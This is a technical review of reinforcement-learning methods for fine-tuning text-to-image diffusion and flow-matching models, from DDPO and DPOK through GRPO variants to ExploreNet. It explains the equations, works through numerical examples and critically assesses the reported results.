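The theorem requires the penalty weight $\beta$ to grow from 0 to $3\alpha$ over four rounds, but the experiment kept it at 1 throughout. If $\alpha$ was as small in training as it was in the evaluation, each round multiplied the effect of the previous one instead of averaging the optimistic rewards across rounds. The theorem therefore does not explain the scores in the table.

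The ten repeated runs did not include images, and the paper does not report how many image runs there were, so the ± values may not show how much the result would vary if someone trained again. The same predictor supplied both the ratings and the final scores, so an average of 8.17 shows only that SEIKO learned, with a limited number of queries, to generate images that this predictor scores highly.

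Later work uses the same set-up but does not resolve the doubt about the bonus. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) repeats the experiment with the aesthetic predictor as a hidden reward and compares its method with both versions of SEIKO and with PPO. That method also uses SEIKO's uncertainty bonus, and none of the baselines is a version of SEIKO with only the penalties.

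## Treating denoising as a sequence of decisions

GRPO-family methods treat every denoising step as an action, unlike the bandit formulation. A fifty-step rollout therefore contains fifty decisions but receives a single rating at the end.

### States, actions and one reward

Reinforcement learning calls such a task a Markov decision process. An agent observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, which depends only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, described denoising in these terms. The state is the current latent $x_t$, the step $t$ and the prompt $c$. The action is the next, slightly cleaner latent $x_{t-1}$. The policy is the generator itself, which draws the next latent from a normal distribution:

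$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\;\sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

The network determines the mean $\mu_\theta$, and a fixed schedule sets the noise level $\sigma_t$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the rater scores the finished image.

The bandit view is the special case with one step. To raise the probability of a good image directly, a one-step method needs $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, which nobody can compute because it sums over every possible path from noise to that image. Reward-weighted regression, a one-step method, instead trains the generator on its own images with extra weight on the well-rated ones, using the ordinary denoising loss as a rough substitute for this probability. In the multi-step view, no substitute is necessary because each step has a normal density with an exact formula.

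### The policy gradient

The aim is to maximise the average reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb E[r(x_0,c)]$ over rollouts. The probability of a whole rollout is a product,

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c),$$

and for any probability, $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Applying this to the average gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

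The initial noise term drops out because $p(x_T)$ does not depend on the weights. Black and colleagues call methods built on this formula denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO.

If the sampler drew $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is standard normal noise, then the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $z_t/\sigma_t$. The update therefore moves the mean in the direction of the noise that the sampler added, in proportion to the reward. For example, suppose the latent is a single number. In one rollout the noise raises it and the rater likes the image, giving a reward of +1. In another the noise lowers it and the rater dislikes the image, giving a reward of −1. Both updates raise the mean, because the negative reward reverses the direction of the second.

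The formula uses only the numerical value of the reward, so a person can supply that value. It also doesn't require the memory that SEIKO uses to backpropagate through all the denoising steps.

Gradient estimates from a few rollouts are very noisy. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the rollout's own actions. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. *DPOK* can instead train a second network to predict the final reward from the current latent. On the prompt "a dog on the moon", using this network as the baseline raised the post-training ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

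### Ratios and clipping

The policy gradient holds only for images from the current generator, so after one update the batch is out of date. To use a batch several times, DDPO multiplies each step's contribution by an importance ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the weights that generated the image. If the updated generator is 10% more likely to take a step than the old one was, that step counts 10% more. The correction is only approximate, because it ignores changes in the steps before and after. It becomes unreliable when the two generators differ too much.

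PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits the difference by clipping. With $A$ for the reward after normalisation, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

For a good image, with $A>0$, the gain stops growing once the ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$, so the step has no further effect on the weights until the next batch. For a bad image, the same happens once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. Black and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.0001, which they describe as very small for reinforcement learning. In each round, they collected 256 images and made four updates, each on 64 of them. Clipping limits the change only within a round, so the generator can still move far from the pretrained model over hundreds of rounds.

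The DDPO experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and no live human raters. The rewards were the size of the compressed image file, the score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, and how well a caption written by another model matched the prompt. For the same number of reward queries, DDPO scored higher than reward-weighted regression on file size and aesthetics. DDPO's advantage could partly have come from fresher data, since reward-weighted regression collected 10,000 images per round. Black and colleagues therefore varied how often the regression method collected new images. More frequent collection improved its results up to a point and then worsened them, and it never matched DDPO.

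### DPOK's penalty

*DPOK* appeared in the same month, May 2023, and added a KL penalty to the policy gradient. The divergence between the distributions of finished images is as hard to compute as their probabilities. But if both models start from the same distribution of initial noise, it is no larger than the sum of the divergences at each step, which for normal distributions with equal variance is

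$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\left[\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{pre}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

This is the step-by-step counterpart of SEIKO's integral. To save computation, DPOK's update omits the part of the gradient that accounts for how a change at one step alters which latents the generator reaches later.

Each single-prompt model was trained on 20,000 generated images scored by ImageReward. People took part only in the evaluation, with eight raters per question, and they preferred the reinforcement learning model to a supervised one on both image quality and agreement with the prompt. In a test on "a green colored rabbit", training with the penalty gave high ImageReward and aesthetic scores, while training without it could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

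Later work disputes the value of the penalty on weak grounds. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) omit it and state that Black and colleagues found it made no difference to final performance. Black and colleagues report no test with and without the penalty. They compared DDPO, which has no penalty, with the published scores for DPOK, and DDPO did better on all four prompts. However, the set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether one model handled all the prompts. The unpenalised run also had a problem, as its aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park", which was not the training reward, began to fall within 25,000 queries. *DPOK* provides more direct evidence about the penalty, but from a single prompt.

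### Why flow-matching models need added noise

Newer open generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 are flow-matching models. Their network predicts a velocity $v_\theta$, and the standard sampler follows it from pure noise at $t=1$ to the image at $t=0$ in steps of length $h$:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

With a deterministic sampler, $x_t$ allows only one next latent. The update therefore has no noise $z_t$ to compare with the reward, and the importance ratio is unusable because all the probability lies at a single point. The initial noise still varies, but it contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

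Two papers from May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (2025) and *DanceGRPO* (2025), solve this by using a stochastic sampler during training. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, write out Flow-GRPO's transition, which in the notation above is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt h\,z,\qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}},$$

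with $z$ standard normal. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the initial noise. The correction therefore removes a little more of the old noise at each step, and the last term puts fresh noise in its place. In the limit of very small steps, the latents at each time $t$ have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler. (The equation in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* leaves out the correction, and without it the images would end up too noisy.)

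The amount of fresh noise falls sharply as denoising proceeds. With 25 evenly spaced steps and Flow-GRPO's default of $a=0.7$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.42 at $t=0.9$, 0.14 at $t=0.5$ and 0.05 at $t=0.1$. The formula gives infinite noise at exactly $t=1$, so a program has to treat the first step separately.

The next latent again has a normal distribution, so DDPO's method applies. After training, the generator can return to the deterministic sampler. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Flow-GRPO raised accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, an automatic test of objects and their arrangement, and from 59% to 92% on text rendering. It also used fewer denoising steps in training to save time. *DanceGRPO* covers diffusion and flow-matching models, for both images and video. It treats the initial noise, the noise level and the steps to train on as settings to choose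 carefully.

### Comparing images within a group

Both methods replace DDPO's running average with a comparison among $G$ images made for the same prompt. The group-relative advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The clipped objective averages over the images and their $T$ steps:

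$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\Vert p_{\text{ref}}).$$

For Flow-GRPO's sampler, the formula that Liu and colleagues give for the KL term at one step simplifies to

$$\frac h2\left(\frac a2+\frac1a\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

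The same change in velocity costs 81 times as much at $t=0.1$, where the image is nearly finished, as at $t=0.9$.

If one image in a group of four succeeds, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, or reward spread, is 0.433. Each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$, and the success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$.

The formula for $A_i$ divides by the spread of rewards in the group, while the version of Flow-GRPO in *CANDOR* divides by the spread across the whole batch. The choice matters when rewards are close together. The table shows this for a batch spread of 0.3, ignoring $\delta$.

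| Rewards in the group | Divided by the group's spread | Divided by a batch spread of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58 three times, +1.73 | −0.83 three times, +2.50 |
| 0.5 four times | 0 four times | 0 four times |
| 0.500, 0.500, 0.501, 0.501 | −1 twice, +1 twice | −0.0017 twice, +0.0017 twice |

Equal rewards give no signal under either version. In the last row, the rewards differ by only 0.001, which may mean nothing to a viewer, but the group version produces advantages of size 1, larger than those of the three failures in the first row. Setting $\delta$ to 0.0001 reduces them only to 0.83. Dividing by the batch spread avoids this amplification as long as rewards elsewhere in the batch vary more.

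Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreNet*, measured the effect of reward spread on training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using an automatic judge to rate the images. They made 16 images per prompt and trained on eight of them. The model learned fastest from the eight with the greatest spread, more slowly from a random eight, and slowest from the eight with the smallest spread. The comparison shows that spread matters, but it does not show how much harm amplifying the differences in low-spread groups did, because those groups also contained less information.

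Group normalisation also affects good/bad labels, even though they cannot differ by a trivial amount. If one image in a group of 24 is good, its advantage is $\sqrt{23}$, or about 4.8, while each of the others gets −0.21, so a rare success has a large influence on the update. A single image labelled bad among 23 good ones gets −4.8, so one labelling mistake by a human evaluator would influence the update just as much.

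### REINFORCE, PPO and several images per prompt

Gupta and colleagues compared REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with PPO, and then combined ideas from both in LOOP (leave-one-out PPO). REINFORCE is simpler and needs less memory, but it can use each batch only once. PPO can use a batch several times but has more settings to tune. LOOP generates $K$ images per prompt and subtracts from each image's reward the average reward of the others. It keeps PPO's ratios and clipping.

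With rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, LOOP's advantages are −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 and 1. These are the differences from the group mean multiplied by 4/3, or in general by $K/(K-1)$, so the leave-one-out average changes only the scale. The substantive difference from the group-relative advantage is that LOOP does not divide by the spread, so a reward difference of 0.001 stays small.

In the experiments, Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on T2I-CompBench, a set of prompts that specify colours, shapes and other attributes. The benchmark's automatic metrics were used for both the training rewards and these test scores. The scores for the trained models are averages of three runs.

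| Method | Images per prompt | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 1 | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 |
| DDPO with PPO clipping | 1 | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| LOOP | 2 | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 |
| LOOP | 3 | 0.752 | 0.622 | 0.735 |
| LOOP | 4 | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 |

PPO beat REINFORCE on all three attributes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the baseline also helped, but on the test prompts the improvement was clear only for texture. In a separate test, PPO without clipping was less stable and ended with lower rewards. They also justify clipping with a theorem that limits how much worse a new policy can be than the old one. The theorem assumes that later rewards count for less, and its bound becomes infinite when they count in full, as they do in denoising, so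 the experiment is better support for clipping.

LOOP with four images per prompt scored highest, 15% above DDPO on colour and 18% on shape. Gupta and colleagues call this better sample efficiency, meaning better performance from the same number of training prompts. But this version of LOOP also used four times as many ratings as DDPO, which generates and rates one image per prompt. With two images per prompt, LOOP used twice as many ratings as DDPO and scored about the same. The paper does not compare the methods at an equal number of ratings, so it does not establish that LOOP uses ratings more efficiently.

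The theory also overstates the benefit. In the paper's proof, averaging over $K$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $K^2$, but the correct factor is $K$, so four rollouts would reduce it to a quarter, not a sixteenth. The proof also leaves out the dependence among the $K$ terms created by the leave-one-out averages.

### Where the exploration comes from

The noise added at each step provides the variation that the policy gradient can use. *Flow-GRPO* reports that reducing this noise made training much less efficient. Later methods learn the noise level or change its schedule, but the standard version draws the noise regardless of which kinds of images have already been rated.

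Images also differ because of their initial noise, but this variation is less useful. One rollout may get a high reward because it had a favourable start, and the update then credits whatever noise the later steps added. These errors cancel out over many rollouts but make each estimate less precise. Starting every image in a group from the same noise would remove them but reduce variety within the group. The policy gradient cannot make favourable starts more common, because the distribution of initial noise is fixed. The human-rated cat experiment made them more common with a separate rule, which drew new starts near those of the good images.

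Varied prompts also help because learning can transfer between them, as Zhang and Liu observed. Black and colleagues trained on prompts describing 45 animals, each riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", but results on this prompt improved during training, which Black and colleagues attribute to transfer from the other prompts. Chae and colleagues trained on the dolphin prompt alone and failed, which fits this explanation, although the two experiments used different rewards and slightly different models.

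In other areas of reinforcement learning, a common device for exploration is a bonus for policy entropy, a measure of how random the actions are. It would do nothing here in its usual form. For a latent of $d$ numbers, the entropy of one denoising step is

$$\frac d2\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2),$$

which depends on the fixed noise level and not on the network's weights. The steps therefore stay exactly as random throughout training, even if the finished images become more and more alike. That happens when the network learns to turn different noise into similar pictures, and the entropy of the individual steps gives no warning of it.

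### What changes from the bandit formulation

Splitting a rollout into steps should let a method work out which steps made the image good, a task known as credit assignment. The bandit formulation cannot do this, and standard Flow-GRPO does not. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that Flow-GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, so the step that placed the lighthouse gets as much credit as the step that sharpened its windows. But the steps have unequal effects. Liu and colleagues made images that shared the same latents up to a given step and measured how similar they were. The first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety.

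*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes several remedies. DenseGRPO predicts the finished image at each step, scores the prediction and credits the step with the gain in score. Its PickScore was 23.1, compared with 22.5 for Flow-GRPO. A reward model can easily supply these scores, but a human rater would have to judge a prediction at every step, which could use up the available ratings in a few rollouts. TreeGRPO lets several rollouts share their early steps and then branch, so any difference in final reward must come from the steps after the branch. It needs ratings only for finished images, and it trained 2.4 times faster.

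The two formulations also differ in how they use old ratings. SEIKO keeps them all for its reward model. DDPO uses each batch for one round and then discards the images, so past ratings affect later training only through the network's weights and the running averages. These averages go out of date as the generator improves, which Gupta and colleagues suggest is why a leave-one-out average from the current batch worked better than DDPO's running mean in a small experiment. Importance ratios could in principle allow old images to be used for longer, and *OP-GRPO* (2026) applies them to flow-matching models for this purpose. This becomes harder as the number of steps grows. If the new generator is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 steps, it is 117 times as likely to produce the whole rollout, and a few such rollouts would dominate an exact correction. A reward model can keep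 using old ratings because a person's rating of an image remains valid when the generator changes.

Standard policy-gradient methods also keep no estimate of uncertainty about the reward. They sample at random from the current generator, without favoring images whose ratings are hard to predict. Reward spread measures how much the known ratings within a group differ, so it can't replace an estimate of uncertainty about images outside the group. Once aerial views of the lighthouse have become rare, a policy-gradient method keeps generating few of them, whereas an upper confidence bound method would favor them.

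## Changing how training images are sampled

A policy-gradient method learns only from the images its sampler produces, so several methods change the sampler during training and go back to the ordinary one afterwards. Some change how strongly the prompt steers a rollout, while others change when and where the sampler adds noise, or which rollouts run to the end. Scoring models rated the training images in all the experiments below.

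### Classifier-free guidance

At each denoising step, most text-to-image models make two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big].$$

With a guidance scale $w$ of 0, the sampler ignores the prompt, and with a scale of 1, it uses the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values move the result past that prediction, further from the one without the prompt. For example, if the model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 5 gives $0.2 + 5 \times (0.3 - 0.2) = 0.7$.

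Strong guidance makes images clearer and closer to the prompt, but also more alike. At each noise level, the combined prediction corresponds to a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability of the prompt given the latent. Suppose the model draws shore views and aerial views of lighthouses equally often when it has no prompt, and that $p(c\mid x)$ for "a lighthouse at night" is 0.9 for the shore view and 0.6 for the aerial view. With $w=1$, shore views are 1.5 times as common as aerial views. With $w=5$, they are 7.6 times as common. (Finished images follow this rule only approximately.)

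### Weak guidance at the start of a rollout

Chae and colleagues use this trade-off in DiffExp. In each training rollout, the guidance scale starts very low and then jumps to its normal value of 5.0 or 7.5, depending on the training method. The early steps largely settle the composition, so weak guidance there allows more variety, and normal guidance afterwards restores the quality. The best switching point they tried was about five steps into a fifty-step rollout. Switching later lowered the rewards and the image quality.

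DiffExp also varies the prompt. The generator receives the prompt as a list of vectors, roughly one per word. DiffExp picks a word $i$ at random and moves its vector $c_i$ away from the vector $c_\varnothing$ of an empty prompt:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_\varnothing + u\,(c_i - c_\varnothing),\qquad u \sim \text{Uniform}(1,\,1.2).$$

This is the guidance formula applied to one word, and it strengthens that word by 10% on average.

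This could help with the "dolphin riding a bike" prompt, on which ordinary training never produced a bicycle. Putting extra weight on "bike" makes a bicycle more likely to appear. If each image draws its own word from the five in the prompt, about 13 images in a batch of 64 will have extra weight on "bike". Once a few bicycles appear, ImageReward can score those images higher, and the updates can make bicycles more common. Chae and colleagues report that the reward on this prompt rose faster with DiffExp than without it.

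The main experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 animal names with the aesthetic predictor as the rater, and on 135 combinations of an animal and an activity with PickScore. They tested DiffExp with DDPO and with AlignProp, a training method that backpropagates the reward model's gradient through the denoising steps. With DiffExp, both methods needed about 20% fewer images to reach the same reward. DiffExp needs no additional ratings and hardly any additional computation.

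The advantage held on prompts outside the training set, with six new animals, such as a lobster, and three new activities, such as driving a car. Models trained with DiffExp also scored higher on ImageReward, which had not supplied the training ratings in these experiments. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against reward hacking. It is better evidence than the training score, but ImageReward is also a scoring model and could misjudge some of the same images. They do not say how many times they repeated each run, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 20% is.

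DiffExp applies both changes only during the first three quarters of training, likely because users will generate images with normal guidance and unweighted prompts. What the network learns under the altered sampler therefore has to carry over to ordinary sampling. The test images were generated with ordinary sampling, so the results show that it did.

In an ablation with AlignProp, the guidance schedule and the word weights each helped alone, and using both worked best. But neither adapts to the ratings, so a prompt that the generator already handles well gets as much random variation as one on which it always fails.

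### Adding noise at only some steps

Other methods change the noise that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add at each denoising step. When every step is noisy, later noise can spoil the image after a good early step, and the update then discourages that good step.

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) restricts both the noise and the training to a window of four consecutive steps out of 25. The remaining steps are deterministic. The window starts at the noisiest steps and moves one step later after every 25 training iterations, so training begins with composition and then turns to detail.

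The method generates and rates as many images as before but is faster because it computes updates for fewer steps. The table compares it with DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, a large open flow-matching model that scored 1.088 on ImageReward before training.

| Method | Steps trained | Seconds per iteration | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO, standard setting | 14 | 291 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO, four random steps | 4 | 150 | 1.335 |
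| DanceGRPO, first four steps | 4 | 150 | 1.235 |
| MixGRPO | 4 | 149 | 1.645 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, window fixed at the start | 4 | 83 | 1.624 |

Training DanceGRPO on only four steps saved the same amount of time but lowered its score. As DanceGRPO still added noise at every step in these runs, much of the difference in reward came from steps it was not training. That probably explains most of MixGRPO's advantage. MixGRPO-Flash saves more time by using a faster solver for the deterministic steps after the window.

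How the window moves seems to matter less. In a separate comparison, ImageReward was 1.629 with the moving window, 1.580 with the window fixed at the start and 1.513 with a random position at each iteration. Windows of one, two, four and six steps scored 1.629, 1.588, 1.629 and 1.547. These scores show no trend with window length, so a difference of about 0.05, like the one between the moving and fixed windows, may be chance.

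Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *E-GRPO*, argue that the late steps contain too little noise to be worth training as they are. When they added noise at only one late step, the images differed so little that their scores varied about as much as if 10% random noise had been added to a finished image. They also trained FLUX.1-dev on different parts of a 16-step rollout, with HPS as the rater. Training on the first eight steps gave an HPS of 0.391, compared with 0.366 for all sixteen and 0.357 for the last eight.

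E-GRPO adds noise at one point in each rollout. If the noise at a step falls below a threshold, the method merges that step with the following ones into a single longer step. The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the length of the step, so merging four equal steps doubles the standard deviation. Merging too many steps hurts performance, and a fixed merge of six steps lowered the HPS to 0.337. The method compares only images that received their noise at the same point, so differences in reward come from the noise added there.

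This requires more ratings, because each prompt needs a separate rated group of images for every point the method trains. At a given group size, training eight points takes eight times as many images as training one. The main comparison lists final scores but not the number of ratings used to reach them.

With HPS and CLIP score as joint rewards, E-GRPO reached an ImageReward of 1.494, against 1.128 for DanceGRPO. That 32% improvement depends heavily on the baseline, since DanceGRPO scored 1.314 in the MixGRPO experiments, which used the same model and rewards but differed in other respects. Merging steps also seems to contribute little. GranularGRPO scored 1.490, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* says that it also adds noise at a single step, chosen at random, but does not merge steps. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the other steps deterministic.

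DenseGRPO instead varies the amount of noise. It adds more at steps where the predicted reward changes most.

### Sharing, dropping and selecting rollouts

Branching, which TreeGRPO also uses, reduces the computation needed to generate a large group of images. Suppose eight images take 24 steps each. If they start as one rollout that splits in two after step 6, and every branch splits again after steps 12 and 18, the sampler computes $6 + 12 + 24 + 48 = 90$ steps instead of 192. Branching doesn't reduce the number of ratings, because each of the eight finished images still needs one.

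*BranchGRPO* (2025) uses branching, prunes some of the branches, and merges the rewards of the finished images to give credit to the steps they share. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports 16% better alignment than DanceGRPO with 55% less training time, and a 4.7-fold speedup for a hybrid version. The survey also describes the number of branches as adapting to the variance of the rewards, but *BranchGRPO* lists adaptive branching as future work. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues with HPS and CLIP rewards, BranchGRPO scored 1.243 on ImageReward, compared with 1.128 for DanceGRPO and 1.436 for MixGRPO. Branching later saves more computation but explores less, because images that share early steps tend to have similar compositions.

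A method can also generate many images and train on only a few. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Expand and Prune*, found that many images in a group have rewards close to the group's average. Their advantages are therefore near zero, so they take as much compute as the others but barely affect the update. Training on the subset of 12 images, out of 24, with the greatest reward variance gave better results than training on all 24. The images in this subset come from the top and bottom of the reward ranking.

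The full method, Pro-GRPO, makes this selection before the images are finished. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it starts 48 ten-step rollouts, keeps 24 at step 5 and keeps 12 of those at step 7. It chooses by estimating the finished image from the current latent in a single step, then decoding and scoring the estimate. Selecting late works better because the estimates improve as denoising proceeds. In a fifty-step test on an older model, selecting at steps 30 and 40 gave an HPS of 0.391, compared with 0.373 for steps 10 and 20.

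With PickScore as the rater, Pro-GRPO reached a training score of 24.01, compared with 23.32 for Flow-GRPO. On GenEval, which it had not trained on, it scored 0.726, compared with 0.719. Ge and colleagues report speedups of 1.26× for this version and 1.41× for a smaller one that starts with 24 rollouts. These figures match one plus the share of computation saved (26% and 41%). Speedup is usually the old computation divided by the new, which would give 1.35× and 1.70×, so the paper seems to understate its speedups.

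The saving comes from updating on 12 images instead of 24. Sampling takes more work, about 324 denoising steps per prompt compared with Flow-GRPO's 240. The number of ratings also rises, from 24 to 84 per prompt, because the reward model scores 48 estimates, then 24 more, then 12 finished images. A reward model can handle this easily, but human raters would have to spend most of their time on blurry estimates.

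SuperFlow, another method in the survey, instead varies the number of images per prompt, generating more for prompts whose rewards vary more. According to the survey, its results are 1.7% to 16% better than Flow-GRPO's, with 5% to 56% as many training steps. But if every image for a prompt fails, the rewards have no variance, so this rule would give the fewest images to cases like the dolphin on a bike.

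### ExploreNet: a separate noise scale for each latent element

All these methods treat every part of the latent alike within a step. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the latent of a 512-by-512 image has 65,536 numbers across 16 channels. Changing some channels rearranges the scene, while changing others affects only fine details. *ExploreNet* (Li et al., September 2026) trains a second network to set how much noise is added to each number.

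The second network is another copy of the Stable Diffusion transformer with a small set of trainable weights. Before each denoising step, it reads the current latent, the step and the prompt, and returns a score $u_j$ for each latent element $j$. The method standardises the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives $\tilde u_j$, and turns them into noise scales:

$$s_j = \exp\big(\text{clip}(\tilde u_j,-1,1)\big),\qquad x_{t-h,j} = \mu_{\theta,j} + \sigma_t\sqrt h\; s_j z_j.$$

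Here $\mu_\theta$ is Flow-GRPO's usual mean for the next latent, and $z_j$ is standard normal noise. Each scale lies between 0.37 and 2.72. Standardising the scores prevents the network from raising them all together, so it has to give some elements more noise than others. The average variance can still change. If half the elements have a scale of 2 and half a scale of 0.5, it is $(4+0.25)/2$, or about 2.1 times the original. In practice, ExploreNet roughly doubled the variance.

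The second network learns from reward spread. If $S_p$ is the spread among the images for prompt $p$, its training signal is

$$B_p = \frac{S_p - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)+\delta},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over all the prompts in the iteration. Three prompts with spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get signals of about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. A clipped policy gradient then makes the noise from the high-spread group more likely, and a small KL penalty holds the noise near the ordinary kind. The generator trains on the same images with the Flow-GRPO objective. After training, Li and colleagues discard the second network, so generating an image costs no more than before.

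Spread is an imperfect target because the network can also raise it by making some of the images worse. If four images each have a reward of 0.8, their spread is zero, and making two of them worse increases it without producing a better one for the generator to learn from. The limits on the noise scales reduce this risk but do not remove it.

Spread is still a useful guide. Li and colleagues trained on eight of every 16 images and tested the results on GenEval2, an automatic test of objects, counts, attributes and positions. The final score was 0.465 with the highest-spread eight, 0.386 with a random eight and 0.258 with the lowest-spread eight. The untrained model scored 0.238, so training on the lowest-spread eight improved the score only slightly. They ran each condition once.

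Channels with larger learned scales changed the picture more when the researchers disturbed them, with a correlation of 0.60 across the 16 channels. With so few channels, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.15 to 0.84. People saw the same pattern in images from the original model. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the change at 2.23 on average for the quarter of channels with the largest scales and 1.52 for the quarter with the smallest.

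### Results and cost

The main experiment used 720 GenEval2 prompts for training and 80 others for testing. A vision-language model rated each image by answering questions about its contents. With 24 images per prompt and three training runs per method, the average test score was 0.566 for ExploreNet and 0.496 for Flow-GRPO. ExploreNet's scores varied much more between runs (standard deviation 0.032, against 0.003 for Flow-GRPO), but the gap between the averages is still large. ExploreNet also averaged higher on the eight other automatic measures, most of which used prompts from other sources.

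ExploreNet trailed Flow-GRPO up to update 600, then led at every later evaluation until training stopped at update 3,000. Each iteration rated 1,536 images and made two updates, so update 600 came after about 460,000 ratings and the full run used 2.3 million. The human-rated cat experiment used only 512. The ExploreNet results therefore do not show how the method performs with a number of ratings that people could supply, and its slow start suggests that it might do worse than Flow-GRPO in that setting.

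The second network increased the time per update from 152 to 189 seconds on 64 GPUs. Over 3,000 updates, that adds about 2,000 GPU hours to roughly 8,100. The network's 2.5 billion parameters must also fit in memory during training. The extra time does not explain the gain, because ExploreNet had reached 0.532 after 2,400 updates, which took about as long as Flow-GRPO's full run of 3,000, and Flow-GRPO finished at 0.496.

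Li and colleagues also conclude that the quality of rollouts matters more than their quantity. ExploreNet with eight images per prompt scored 0.539, compared with 0.498 for Flow-GRPO with 24. However, the runs with eight images used three times as many prompts per iteration, so the total number of ratings was the same. The result shows that ExploreNet works with small groups, but not that it works with few ratings. With ten denoising steps instead of 25, its advantage on GenEval2 shrank, with scores of 0.427 and 0.415.

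### Does the shape of the noise matter more than the amount?

ExploreNet adds more noise overall, so its advantage might come from the amount of noise rather than where it is added. Li and colleagues tested this with a run that multiplied the noise by 1.41 everywhere, matching ExploreNet's average variance. They also tested "privileged selection", which generates 48 images per prompt, scores them all, and trains on the 12 best and 12 worst. The table shows a single training run for each method.

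| Measure | Flow-GRPO | Uniformly larger noise | Privileged selection | ExploreNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval2 | 0.498 | 0.437 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| Language-model judge, 1 to 5 | 4.55 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 4.70 |
| GenEval | 0.692 | 0.735 | 0.721 | 0.745 |
| VVRBench-Fast (layout) | 0.762 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.808 |
| PickScore | 0.845 | 0.849 | 0.846 | 0.851 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.301 | 0.303 | 0.296 | 0.302 |
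| HPS v3 | 8.31 | 8.42 | 8.20 | 8.66 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.50 | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.60 |
| ImageReward | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.26 |

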